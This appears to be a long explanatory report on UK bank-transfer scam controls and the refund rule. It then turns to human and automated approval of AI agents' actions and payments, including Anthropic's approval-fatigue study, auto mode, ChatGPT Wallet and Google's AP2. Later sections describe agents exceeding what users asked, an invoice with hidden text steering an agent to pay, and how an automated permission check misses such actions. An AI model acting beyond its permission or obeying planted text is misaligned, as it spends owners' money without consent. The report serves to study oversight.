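How well a control works depends on the type of scam. The Payment Systems Regulator's *2024 APP scam performance data* (2026) covers the 14 largest banking groups up to October 2024. Purchase scams, in which the goods never arrive, made up 73% of cases but 27% of losses. Investment scams made up 4% of cases and 25% of losses.

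### Payee name checks

Banks route a British transfer by sort code and account number, so for years the name a customer typed had no effect on where the money went. Confirmation of Payee added a name check. When a customer sets up a new payee, their bank asks the receiving bank whether the name matches the one on the account, and shows the customer the result before they pay. If the names nearly match, the bank shows the customer the real one. If they don't match, it warns the customer, who can usually pay anyway.

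The check helps most when the victim expects to pay somebody in particular.

| Scam | What the victim believes | Likely result of the name check |
|---|---|---|
| Redirected invoice | He is paying his usual builder | No match |
| Bank impersonation | He is moving savings to a safe account in his own name | No match, unless the caller gives him another name to type |
| Purchase | He is buying a phone from an online seller | Match, if the seller gave the account's real name |
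| Investment | He is funding a trading account | Match, if the fraudster supplied the account's real name |

In *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week*, the Payment Systems Regulator calls the name check an "invaluable tool" and reports that more than 320 organisations offer it. That figure shows how widely customers see the check, but not how often they abandon a payment because of it.

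Frontier Economics did not estimate the separate effect of the name check. Its data start in April 2023, but the largest banks, covering some 90% of transfers, had introduced the check by about 2020. Frontier's accompanying technical report shows that losses to invoice fraud, the type of scam that a name check is best suited to stop, have fallen since April 2023. But losses to romance fraud fell too, and a name check helps much less when the victim believes she knows the fraudster. The fall in invoice fraud is therefore weak evidence that the check works. A better test would take the firms that joined in the later stages of the rollout, in 2023 and 2024, and compare redirected payments into their accounts before and after they joined.

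The EU's version, Verification of Payee, became compulsory for banks in the euro area on 9 October 2025. Cyprus Mail reported a 15% rise in euro-area transfer fraud for the second half of 2025, but that figure is almost useless for judging the check's effect. The check was compulsory for only the last 12 weeks of that period, and the figure covers all transfer fraud, including the kinds a name check can't detect.

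### Warnings

Modern scam warnings start with a risk score, which the bank's software calculates from details such as the amount, the payee and the customer's habits. If the payment looks risky, the app may ask what it is for and warn about a scam that fits the answer. A customer who says he is moving money to keep it safe might see a warning that banks never ask customers to do this.

About 15 of the 23 firms in Frontier Economics' sample had changed their warnings since April 2023. Many had stopped relying on simple amount thresholds and now used risk to decide which payments got a warning. Some tested different wordings for different scams and amounts. Those tests could be good evidence if the firms assigned the wordings at random, but Frontier doesn't report the results.

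One bank added an indicator to its app showing whether the bank was currently on the phone to the customer, and introduced detection rules for the same scam. By the bank's own figures, reports of bank impersonation have since fallen by more than 70%. That figure covers both changes, so it doesn't isolate the indicator's effect. Some of the drop would probably have happened anyway, because impersonation losses fell across the industry. But the indicator has a clear advantage over a general warning, because it gives the customer a specific fact that contradicts a scammer's claim to be calling from the bank.

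Another large firm spent £3.6 million on staff who speak to customers about risky payments, which raised its capacity by 42%. It reports that in 2025 it detected 53% of scam payments by value before they went through, which implies about 37% in 2021. The 2025 figure is probably a little too high, because missed scams are counted only once victims notice them.

A third firm roughly tripled its weekly alerts during 2025, and the value of fraud it prevented rose by 193%, so it stopped nearly as much fraud per alert as before. Either its earlier alerts had missed a lot of detectable fraud, or criminals were attempting more.

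Warnings fail most often when the victim trusts the fraudster more than the bank. Firms told Frontier that some customers in romance and investment scams ignored warnings and refused to believe they were being deceived. Staff call persuading these customers "breaking the spell". It can take several phone calls, some lasting hours, and some customers still insist on paying. A single small purchase, by contrast, looks so ordinary that it is unlikely to trigger a software warning. One firm described prevention in such cases as "almost non-existent".

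### Holding a payment

A delay helps because many scams depend on urgency. While the bank holds the £8,000, the man can hang up, talk to his daughter or take a call from the bank's real fraud team.

British banks normally have to complete a transfer by the end of the next business day. A law in force since 30 October 2024 lets them hold it for up to three more business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and need time to investigate.

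The main argument for holding money before it leaves is that little of it is recovered afterwards. In the first year of the refund rule, sending firms recovered 16% of the value of refundable claims from the receiving firms, and they got some money back in 28% of cases.

Eight firms told Frontier Economics that they had introduced holds or pauses for risky payments. One of them built a system to hold suspicious payments and release them after investigation. Its scam losses were about 50% below forecast, even though it was handling many more payments. However, the forecast was the firm's own, and the firm had also introduced new detection models and clearer warnings.

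Frontier's data don't show how much the holds achieved across the industry, because firms did not supply comparable figures on how many payments they held or how many of those were genuine. A simple comparison of national losses before and after October 2024 can't separate the effect of the new law from that of the refund rule, because the law took effect only three weeks after the rule.

Scams are too rare for banks to hold every transfer. In the year after the refund rule began, Frontier counted about 90 scam payments per million transfers, with an average value of £749. If a bank holds the riskiest 1% of transfers, and that group includes half of all scam payments, 45 of every 10,000 held payments are scams, or one in 222. Even if the bank stops all 45, it saves an average of £3.37 per hold, probably less than the cost of a phone call. If better software lets the bank find the same 45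 scams by holding only the riskiest 0.1%, one hold in 22 is a scam and the average saving rises to about £34.

### The refund rule

Before October 2024, a victim's chance of a refund depended heavily on their bank. Most large banks followed a voluntary code, under which the sending bank refunded many victims and the receiving bank generally paid nothing. In 2023, members of the code refunded 68% of losses, while other firms refunded 17%. In the final months before the rule took effect, the 14 largest banking groups refunded between 24% and 85% of losses, according to the Payment Systems Regulator.

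The new rule took effect on 7 October 2024. If the man with the "safe account" has a valid claim, his bank must normally refund him within five business days, though it can pause that period to investigate. It may deduct an excess of up to £100. It then recovers half of the refund from the firm that held the fraudster's account. If the bank deducts the full £100, the man gets back £7,900 and each firm pays £3,950.

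Splitting the cost equally gives the receiving firm a reason to look for warning signs that only it can see, such as a new account that takes in large sums from strangers and empties within minutes. The industry calls such accounts mule accounts.

Firms don't have to refund more than £85,000 per claim. In the first year, 108 refundable claims at the surveyed firms, fewer than one in a thousand, exceeded this cap. The firms voluntarily refunded 36% of the amount above it.

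The rule also expects some care from customers, who must:

- consider clear warnings that a payment is probably a scam
- report the scam promptly, and within 13 months of the last payment
- answer the firm's reasonable questions about the claim
- report the scam to the police, or let the firm do so, if asked.

A firm can refuse a refund on these grounds only if the customer was grossly negligent, which is much worse than ordinary carelessness. It can't do so, or deduct the excess, if the customer was vulnerable in a way that made the scam materially harder to avoid.

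Firms reject about 3% of claims for lack of caution. Most large firms rarely or never do, while one firm that had not joined the voluntary code rejected 28% by value. The most common reason was that the customer had not answered questions about the claim. British victims therefore seldom lose a refund for ignoring a warning. In much of Europe, approving the payment with a fingerprint may be enough to lose it.

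The rule protects individuals, very small businesses and small charities. It doesn't cover payments abroad, payments to crypto exchanges, or transfers to another account the customer controls. It also excludes ordinary disputes about goods, such as a sofa in the wrong colour.

### Did the rule reduce scams?

Frontier collected monthly data from 23 firms that handle 95% of Faster Payments, surveyed the industry and interviewed 25 organisations. It compared scams from April to December 2023 with those from October 2024 to September 2025. It treated the nine months in between separately, because firms already knew the final rules and were preparing for them.

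Victims of recent scams have had less time to come forward, so Frontier counted only losses reported within six months of the payment. It then fitted the equation

Yₜ = α + β₁Tₜ + β₂Pₜ + summer adjustments + εₜ,

where Yₜ is the value of scams in month t, Tₜ is 1 during the preparation period and 0 otherwise, and Pₜ is 1 once the rule is in force. The summer adjustments allow for a peak in losses every year, and εₜ is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. The important number is β₂, the average monthly difference from 2023. It came to −£6.1 million, a fall of 21%, or £73 million a year.

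The estimate varies somewhat with the choices behind it, as Frontier Economics found when it tried alternatives.

| Version of the calculation | Monthly fall in losses |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | £6.1 million |
| Preparation period starts three months earlier | £7.0 million |
| Preparation period starts three months later | £5.5 million |
| Seasonal adjustment for July only | £7.2 million |
| No seasonal adjustment | About £7.7 million |

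Losses also fell from £181 to £116 per £1 million transferred, so the drop was not simply due to people making fewer transfers. The estimated reduction may be slightly too high because firms began supplying the data in December 2025, before victims of scams from July to September had had a full six months to report them.

Even if the fall is real, it is hard to attribute to the rule, because the rule applied to every firm at once and left no control group. Losses were also falling before the rule took effect. At the 14 largest groups, they were 18% lower in the first half of 2024 than a year earlier. Preparation for the rule probably explains some of that drop, but many of these banks already refunded victims, so the rule gave them less new reason to stop their own customers' payments.

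The best evidence for the rule comes from differences between firms. The five firms whose accounts had received the most scam money, relative to their total payments, cut that rate by between 52% and 94%. The five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%, and some made no progress. The pattern was similar for scam payments sent by firms' own customers. The worst firms faced the largest new bills, so one would expect this pattern if the bills pushed firms to reduce scams.

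Chance would also produce some of this pattern, since a firm tends to do better after an exceptionally bad year. But luck alone is unlikely to explain cuts of more than half at all five of the worst firms, and interviews support the financial explanation. One firm expected its losses to rise to as much as £20 million a year under the rule. Its chief executive led a review of its controls, and the firm called its potential losses "the main driver behind the investment".

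Firms did most to improve their software for monitoring customers' outgoing payments, and 20 of the 23 said they had increased this work. Several also tightened checks on new accounts and watched incoming money more closely. One large bank said the equal split had strengthened its internal case for spending on mule detection, although it had already planned many of its controls on outgoing payments.

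The Payment Systems Regulator attributes the whole £73 million fall to its policy. Frontier Economics concludes only that the rule drove the fall "at least partially", which fits the evidence better. Scams might have grown without the rule, in which case the rule prevented more than the comparison with 2023 suggests.

Fraudsters also adapted. The number of scam payments fell at first but reached 44,600 in June 2025, above the 2023 peak. Most of the increase was in small purchase scams. Some firms also reported that, after they tightened controls on large transfers, fraudsters told victims to make several smaller ones. The average number of payments per claim rose from 1.7 to 2 in July 2025. A cumulative limit on payments to new payees would catch some of this payment splitting.

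### Who gained, who paid and where the fraud went

Refunds rose from 54% of losses before the rule to 65% after it, so about a third of the money lost to these scams still isn't refunded. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) gives a higher figure of 88% for the 18 months to March 2026 because it leaves out claims that firms judged ineligible. A victim whose claim qualifies will therefore probably get most of the money back.

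The share still varies by firm, from 21% to 94%, though differences in record-keeping explain some of that gap. The average rose from 16% to 35% among firms outside the old code and from 64% to 73% among its former members.

Firms refund about the same total as before, because they now refund a larger share of a smaller loss. Their extra costs come from preventing fraud and handling claims, and Frontier estimates these costs at £44 million to £56 million a year. Subtracting them from the £73 million fall in losses leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. The cost estimate relies on figures from firms, which found it hard to separate spending caused by the rule from spending they would have done anyway.

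That benefit could disappear if the rule pushed fraud elsewhere. Consumers' losses to scams that sent money abroad, which the rule doesn't cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Frontier also estimates that slow-to-surface scams may have fallen by another £18 million a year. If both changes were entirely due to the rule, the result would be

£73m + £18m − £39m − (£44m to £56m) = −£4m to £8m.

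Frontier can't tell how much of the foreign increase the rule caused. Scam payments to crypto exchanges also rose, from about £59 million to £153 million, but they were growing before the rule, and many firms already count them in the main figures.

Investment scams are the largest gap in the evidence. Among 594 cases handled by Refundee, a claims company, victims took as long as 18 months on average to report them. Most investment scams from the rule's first year would therefore not have appeared in Frontier's data. Some victims may also miss the 13-month deadline and lose their right to a refund, which a one-year study could not detect.

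### Why UK Finance's figures went up

UK Finance reported that APP losses rose by 19% in 2025, from £484 million to £576 million. UK Finance and Frontier date losses differently, so this rise does not necessarily contradict Frontier's finding. If a woman pays into a fake investment fund in March 2024 and her bank closes her claim in September 2025, UK Finance counts the loss in 2025 and Frontier dates it to March 2024. Much of the rise in investment claims in 2025 therefore probably reflects scams from before the refund rule.

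Investment scams don't explain the whole increase, because UK Finance's figure without them was still 21% higher in the second half of 2025 than in the same period of 2023. Frontier found a similar rise of 20% when it arranged its own data by claim date. The similarity gives some confidence in the data but doesn't explain why claims for the other scams rose. Romance scams may account for some of the increase, because they can also take a long time to surface.

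Another possibility is that scams began to grow again towards the end of 2025, after Frontier's data stop. Refunds under the rule reached £72.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, the highest quarterly total since the rule began, according to the Payment Systems Regulator. Some of the growth in refunds is expected as slower scams from the rule's first year come to light. Data for 2026 by payment date would show whether scams did grow.

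### Do refunds make customers careless?

Several payment firms told Frontier that refunds give customers less reason to be careful. For example, a man buying £400 trainers from a stranger online has less reason to check that the seller has them if his bank will refund him. One firm said that "the incentive for customers to be cautious has been taken away", but admitted that it couldn't prove the consequences.

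The best reason to doubt that the refund rule makes people take many more risks is that few know about it. In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers were aware of the rule, and only about half of victims had tried to get their money back. Some people who don't know about the rule may still assume that banks refund fraud.

The share of claims from previous claimants was already rising before October 2024 and did not rise faster afterwards, as it should have done if refunds taught people to be careless. Among past victims, 53% of those who had received a refund were confident of getting one in future, compared with 30% of those who had not. But the Payment Systems Regulator's *International Fraud Awareness Week* describes research in which refunded victims said they felt more vigilant about fraud, although people's accounts of their own vigilance are weak evidence of how they behave.

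The low rate of claims rejected for lack of caution is little evidence that customers are being careful, though the regulator cites it as reassurance. Firms can reject a claim on this ground only if the customer was grossly negligent, and some firms have never tried, so customers could become noticeably more careless without changing the rate.

If refunds make customers careless, the effect is most likely in small purchases. Purchase scam payments rose by more than 10% after the rule began, but criminals shifting to payments that banks rarely question could also have caused that rise. The optional excess, which lets firms deduct up to £100 from a refund, offers a way to test this. Among firms outside the old code, nine of the ten with available data deduct it, compared with five of the 11 former members. A customer who loses £90 gets nothing back from a firm that deducts the full £100. If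 refunds encourage carelessness, scams below £100 should have grown faster at firms that don't deduct the excess.

False claims, in which a person invents a scam, are a separate problem from carelessness. Suspected cases rose from about 1,500 to 2,600 a quarter, with the increase concentrated in a few firms. Confirmed false claims make up only 0.5% of claims by value.

### When an agent prepares or sends the transfer

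An agent that pays bills can run a name check every time, and callers can't rush it. But a fraudster can write on an invoice that the supplier "now trades under its parent company's name", and the agent may believe this just as a victim believes a fraudster on the phone. A firm should therefore have a fixed rule that holds any payment when the payee's name doesn't match, and the owner should see the bank's result directly instead of the agent's description of it.

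If an AI agent receives a scam warning and goes ahead with the payment, the account owner never had the chance to consider the warning. A British bank might still argue that she failed to meet the standard of caution because she chose to let software deal with her bank. She could reply that she wasn't grossly negligent. The answer is uncertain because the rule was written for people who read their own warnings.

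Whether the refund rule applies may depend on who approved the payment. The rule covers cases where a fraudster deceives a consumer into transferring money. If the owner of a very small business approves a £3,150 transfer because of a false invoice, her case fits that description. If hidden text in the invoice leads her agent to pay without asking her, the fraudster has deceived the software, and the bank could argue that nobody deceived her. She might instead claim that the payment was unauthorised, but she did give the agent permission to pay. Her own approval could therefore make a refund easier to get in Britain, even though it failed to stop the fraud. The rule covers only bank transfers within the UK, so it does not apply if the agent pays in stablecoins.

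## The Claude Code approval study: how often people catch a bad request

Requiring approval for an agent's payments protects the owner only if she notices the bad ones. No study appears to have measured how often people catch bad payments when real money is at stake. The best large measurement comes from software development, where some people approve an AI agent's actions dozens or hundreds of times a day.

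Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is an agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode it asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, after enough of these requests people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue, and it is also known as confirmation fatigue.

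### One dangerous command per session

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports a test of how carefully people review such requests. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, so approving it did no damage.

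Only 143 testers refused, a catch rate of 13.6%, with a margin of error of about 2.1 percentage points. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests.

The fall from 17% to 5% looks like confirmation fatigue, but fatigue within the session can't be the main reason for the misses, because about 83% of testers approved the command even early in a session. Some testers may already have had a habit of clicking "approve". Others may not have understood the command, or may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do much harm.

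The size of the fall is also uncertain, because Anthropic doesn't say how many testers got past 50 requests or whether it chose when to make the swap at random. If 100 testers got that far, 5% is only five people. The testers who got that far may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

In everyday use, Claude Code's users approve 97% of individual requests. When the agent presents a whole plan for approval, they reject it 39% of the time. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many users approve individual requests by reflex.

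The 97% is weak evidence of that, because most requests are harmless. If one payment in 500 is bad, a perfect reviewer still approves 99.8% of payments. The comparison with plans is also inconclusive, because a user can reject a safe plan when she prefers a different approach, but a request to run a routine command gives her little to disagree with. *Let the Agent Do It?*, a 2026 study of software practitioners, suggests that people who approve repeatedly may be acting from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, so their approvals don't show growing trust.

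Records of real code reviews are ambiguous in the same way. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in their earliest reviews to 42.4% in their latest, while the number of comments they left fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. But the agents were updated during the period and the study had no measure of code quality, so some reviewers may have approved more because the code had improved.

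A planted command avoids this problem because the researchers know the right answer. Every approval is a miss, whatever the tester was thinking.

Frequent requests can also lead people to turn the check off. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code's users had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31 reports, the approval request showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

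### An automated check in place of the person

Anthropic ran its study to test auto mode, an alternative to human approval. Fixed rules let safe actions through, and an AI model reviews the rest by comparing the proposed command with what the user asked for. This model doesn't see the agent's explanations, so they can't lead it to a bad decision. After a block, the agent usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. Manual approval resumes after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

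The automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%) and did no worse in long sessions. Anthropic also counted the cases in which the check and the tester disagreed, so we can work out how many commands both caught and how many both missed.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
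| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers' review after the check would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943. If the testers' misses had been independent of the check's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands the check allowed. They caught six, so the testers and the check tended to miss the same commands, as Citibank's approvers missed the same error.

"Clearly dangerous" commands are an easy test for software designed to block them. Anthropic had earlier tried the check on 52 actions from real sessions in which its agent had gone further than the user wanted. It missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly counted the user as having agreed to the action. For example, a user who said "clean up the PR" (a proposed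 set of code changes) had not agreed to overwrite the project's history. A check on payments could make the same mistake by treating last month's approval of a supplier's invoice as permission to pay that supplier's new account.

The check also blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. But *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test using deliberately ambiguous requests, found that it missed considerably more than Anthropic had reported.

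Anthropic's evidence from real use is harder to interpret because users chose between manual approval and the automated check, and people who approve commands by hand may do riskier work. Anthropic had an AI model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

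Anthropic also sells auto mode, which did better in the study. It made auto mode the default on several subscription plans from 14 August, and announced in October that it would extend this to most Claude apps. This commercial interest is a good reason for someone else to repeat the study, although it alone would hardly explain a gap between 13.6% and 89%. Anthropic has said that auto mode's check can't replace careful human review when the stakes are high, and that it is arguably a step backwards for people who read every request.

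The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted the main result. "Confirmation fatigue is real," he wrote, and he agreed that the automated check was better than constant approvals. But he noted that the check still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection. His own approach was to look for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. For payments, the nearest equivalent is a separate account holding no more than the owner can afford to lose.

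### From commands to payments

A tester who approved the dangerous command lost nothing. An owner spending her own money would probably be more careful, and she needs no technical knowledge to read a payee's name and an amount. But a fake £3,150 invoice in a regular supplier's name can look just like a real one, while anyone who reads and understands a dangerous command can see the danger. People might therefore catch far more than 13.6% of large payments to strangers, and far less than 13.6% of payments to a supplier's supposed new account.

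Payment requests also arrive more slowly. An agent that pays 12 bills a month takes more than four months to make 50 requests, so its owner is unlikely to tire of them the way a programmer does in an afternoon. An agent that buys supplies for a busy office could make that many in a week.

The catch rate strongly affects which payments are worth checking. In the earlier example, where each approval costs $2 and one payment in 500 is bad, a catch rate of 50% made checking worthwhile only for payments above $2,000. That threshold rises to about $7,400 at a catch rate of 13.6%, and to $20,000 at 5%.

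### Approving purchases in experiments

*Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) cites a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% said they would hand routine shopping tasks to an agent, but only about one in ten would let it complete a purchase by itself.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) comes closest to repeating Anthropic's study with purchases. In August, 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Two of the seven were purchases, a $12 travel insurance policy and a $25 airport lounge pass.

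Of the people who had to approve every action, 35% approved the insurance and 32% approved the lounge pass. For another group, an AI model cleared eight actions automatically and left ten for the person, including all seven unrequested ones. In this group, 50% approved the insurance and 39% approved the lounge pass. Across all seven unrequested actions, they refused 54%, compared with 60% in the group that saw everything. That difference may be chance, but the second group did no better, even though they had fewer requests to read and so should have had more attention for each.

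A third group first set its own rules for spending money and three other kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. Of these 35 people, 31 chose "ask" for spending. When the agent asked, 61% of them approved the insurance and 61% approved the lounge pass. People who would have refused may have been more likely to choose "never", so those who were asked may have been more willing to approve. Yet by the end of the day, the third group as a whole had let through more of the seven unrequested actions than either of the other groups.

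These approvals aren't as clearly mistakes as approving a dangerous command. Someone offered $12 trip insurance may decide she wants it, especially when the money isn't real. The experiment also lasted about 11 minutes, so it can't show whether fewer requests would help over several months.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) comes closer to banking. It had 248 people supervise an agent in simulated everyday tasks, including one that called for two currency exchanges. The agent's plan combined both exchanges into one step, so the agent would make only one of them. Two groups could not edit the plan, and only 11% of the first and 20% of the second said they didn't trust it. The second group had to approve each action before the agent took it, but nobody in either group ended up with both exchanges. A person who checks payments one at a time can easily overlook a missing one.

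Supervising an agent can also narrow what people look at. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested web agents on sites with manipulative designs, such as defaults that favour the seller. In 14 of 16 tasks, human supervision reduced the number of people who fell for these designs. But one participant said of the agent's choice, "I did not even see other ones." An approval screen for a purchase has the same weakness if it shows only the product the agent picked.

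### What restores attention

Researchers studied repeated requests long before AI agents existed. Böhme and Köpsell's field experiment *Trained to accept?* tested different versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Users were more likely to accept blindly when the dialog looked more like a software licence agreement, which suggests they were responding to its familiar look rather than its text.

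A later paper, *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018), used brain scans and eye tracking to measure how attention to computer security warnings changed over a five-day working week. Attention fell with repetition but recovered at least partly between days, which is encouraging for an agent that asks for confirmation only occasionally. In a separate three-week field experiment, people heeded permission warnings less over time, but the decline was much smaller when the warnings' appearance kept changing. Slight changes like these led people to heed warnings "20 percent more of the time", according to BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018).

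A colour change may make an owner look at the screen again, but she still can't spot a false account number if the screen shows only the supplier's name. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much it helps to give reviewers better information. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's actions in email, document and purchasing tasks. In one example, an agent has been told to send an auditor only summary totals, but it asks to send a file it built from the full invoice records. The request looks fine unless the reviewer knows where the file came from.

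Volunteers who saw only a short description refused 45% of the bad requests. The rate rose to 57% with the exact details of the action and to 68% with the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. It reached 76% when the screen also connected the relevant steps and stated their combined effect. Most of the benefit came from showing people the facts, and the last increase could be due to chance. The fullest display doubled the typical decision time from 16 to 33 seconds, and volunteers using it refused 14% of harmless requests, up from 8%.

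Half the requests in this experiment were bad, which would keep anybody alert. If the same refusal rates applied to 1,000 payments, two of them bad, the fullest display would raise the average number of bad payments caught from 0.9 to 1.5 and the number of good payments refused from 83 to 141. In practice, people who see so few bad payments would probably refuse far fewer payments of either kind.

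*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

Learning about a past mistake may also help. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers checked an agent's code, some of which contained hidden defects. They caught 28 of 71 defects, and when they missed one, they usually rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They caught 28% of the defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, after the researchers showed them how their earlier solutions had done. Every participant got this feedback, so practice could explain some of the gain.

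A visible failure had a shorter effect. The programmers caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task where the agent's code had obviously failed, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed a task correctly in between. This comparison is based on very few people. If the result holds up, an owner who has just caught her agent making a mistake will check its next payment carefully, but may relax again after one correct payment.

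The table sets the measured effects side by side. The tasks were so different that only the change within each row means much.

| Change | Bad items caught without it | Bad items caught with it | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in a session, not after 50 requests (Anthropic) | 5% | 17% | Different testers may have reached 50 requests |
| 10 requests instead of 18 (Yan) | 60% | 54% | Too short for much fatigue |
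| Full information and combined effect (Hossain and colleagues) | 45% | 76% | Half the requests were bad |
| Results of earlier checks (Dissanayake and colleagues) | 28% | 51% | Practice may have helped |

Reducing the number of requests may still be worthwhile for the time it saves, but there is little evidence that it makes people careful. The larger gains came from showing reviewers more about each request or about their own past performance. British banks have similarly tailored scam warnings to the payment.

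An agent can ask less often if the owner approves a plan, such as paying all of next week's bills, and the agent checks with her again only at chosen points. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) compared checks during a task with a single check at the end. Of 48 participants, 81% preferred the intermediate checks, which cut task time by about 14%. The study measured speed and preference, so it doesn't show whether people stayed attentive.

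### What a payment version of the study would need

So that participants have something to lose, researchers could give each person $100 to keep, have an agent pay simulated bills from it over several weeks, and deduct any bad payment the person approved. Bad payments should be rare, and participants should be randomly assigned to get them after either five requests or 50. Randomizing the timing would resolve the main uncertainty in Anthropic's figures for long sessions.

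The researchers should also vary the kind of bad payment. People have to notice different things to catch a supplier's changed account number, an extra zero, a bill paid twice or an unrequested $12 add-on, and a single catch rate would hide those differences. The researchers should also count how many good payments people refuse, because someone who refuses every payment has a perfect catch rate.

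Another group should know in advance that one of the payments is wrong. If these people catch 90% of the changed account numbers and everyone else catches 15%, the problem is inattention. If both groups catch 15%, the screen doesn't show enough to reveal the fraud.

If the study showed each person one bad payment, about 100 people per group would usually be enough to tell a catch rate of 17% from one of 5%. Testing four kinds of bad payment at two points in the sequence would take eight such groups, or roughly 800 people, which is fewer than Anthropic recruited. Detecting smaller differences would take more people, with nearly 400 per group needed to tell 50% from 40%.

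## ChatGPT Wallet and Google's payment mandates: approving each purchase or setting limits in advance

ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November 2026, requires the user to approve every purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol supports this too, but it also lets the user sign a set of limits in advance so that the agent can buy within them while she is away.

### A purchase with ChatGPT Wallet

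The Wallet works through "dots", OpenAI's always-on personal agents. It is initially open to American ChatGPT Pro subscribers who are at least 18 and have an eligible US-issued card, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026). OpenAI built it with American Express, Mastercard and Visa.

Suppose a woman who has added her card to ChatGPT Wallet asks her agent to find her a rain jacket. The agent fills a basket at an online shop, and she then sees the items, the total and the card to be charged. She approves the purchase with Face ID, a fingerprint or a similar check. *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that the card network then issues a payment token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date. Her real card is charged, but neither the agent nor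 the shop sees its number. Each approval also creates a record of what she allowed the agent to buy, according to *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026).

With the Wallet, the agent has no card number to spend until the user has approved the purchase. This is a stronger safeguard than only instructing the agent to ask permission, which it may one day fail to do. But if the user has left her browser signed in to a shop that stores her card, an agent that controls the browser might be able to buy there without the Wallet.

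Substitute numbers mainly protect against theft, and they don't help if the shopper approves the wrong jacket. If criminals break into the jacket shop's database, they find only the substitute, so she can keep her real card. How useful the substitute is to them depends on how tightly the network has restricted it. A number that works once, at one shop and for one amount, is useless after the sale, but one that stays valid for a month is nearly as useful to a thief as the original.

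Her card's existing protections still apply to eligible disputes, such as a defective item, and the shop still handles delivery and returns.

*OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects users, who now approve each purchase, to eventually leave whole purchases to the agent. Users would approve these purchases in advance and limit how much the agent can spend, what it can buy and for how long. There would also be stronger safeguards, including biometric checks and clear records. OpenAI gave no date beyond "over time", but Google's protocol already describes in detail how this later stage could work.

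### Two mandates and a separate screen

Google's protocol, AP2, is a set of technical rules that shops, wallets and payment firms can build into their systems. The first version had three kinds of signed record, called intent, cart and payment mandates, according to the documentation of FARIGATE, which sells software for checking agents' actions. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two. A checkout mandate proves to the shop that the agent may buy particular goods, and a payment mandate proves to the payment firms that it may pay for them.

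Besides the agent and the shop, a payment involves three other roles. The credential provider, which could be a digital wallet, supplies the card token. The payment processor handles the shop's side of the payment. The "trusted surface" is a separate screen where the user reads and approves the mandates.

This screen must not run on an AI model. Fixed code must also perform every check of a mandate, even at a company that uses AI for the rest of its work. The specification treats the agent as a potential attacker, so the agent can carry a mandate between the parties but can't change it without being detected.

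Digital signatures and hashes are standard tools for detecting alterations. A digital signature is a piece of data that only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone with the matching public key can verify. A hash is a short value computed from a document, so if the shop changes one digit of a price, the hash changes.

### When the user is present

In the simpler arrangement, the user approves the finished basket, much as she does with ChatGPT Wallet. AP2's *Flow Examples* sets out the steps, which run roughly as follows:

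1. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs a checkout that states what it is selling and for how much.
2. The agent prepares a checkout mandate and a payment mandate for that purchase and passes them to the separate screen.
3. The user reads them there, proves who she is and consents. The screen then signs both mandates.
4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which verifies it and returns a card token.
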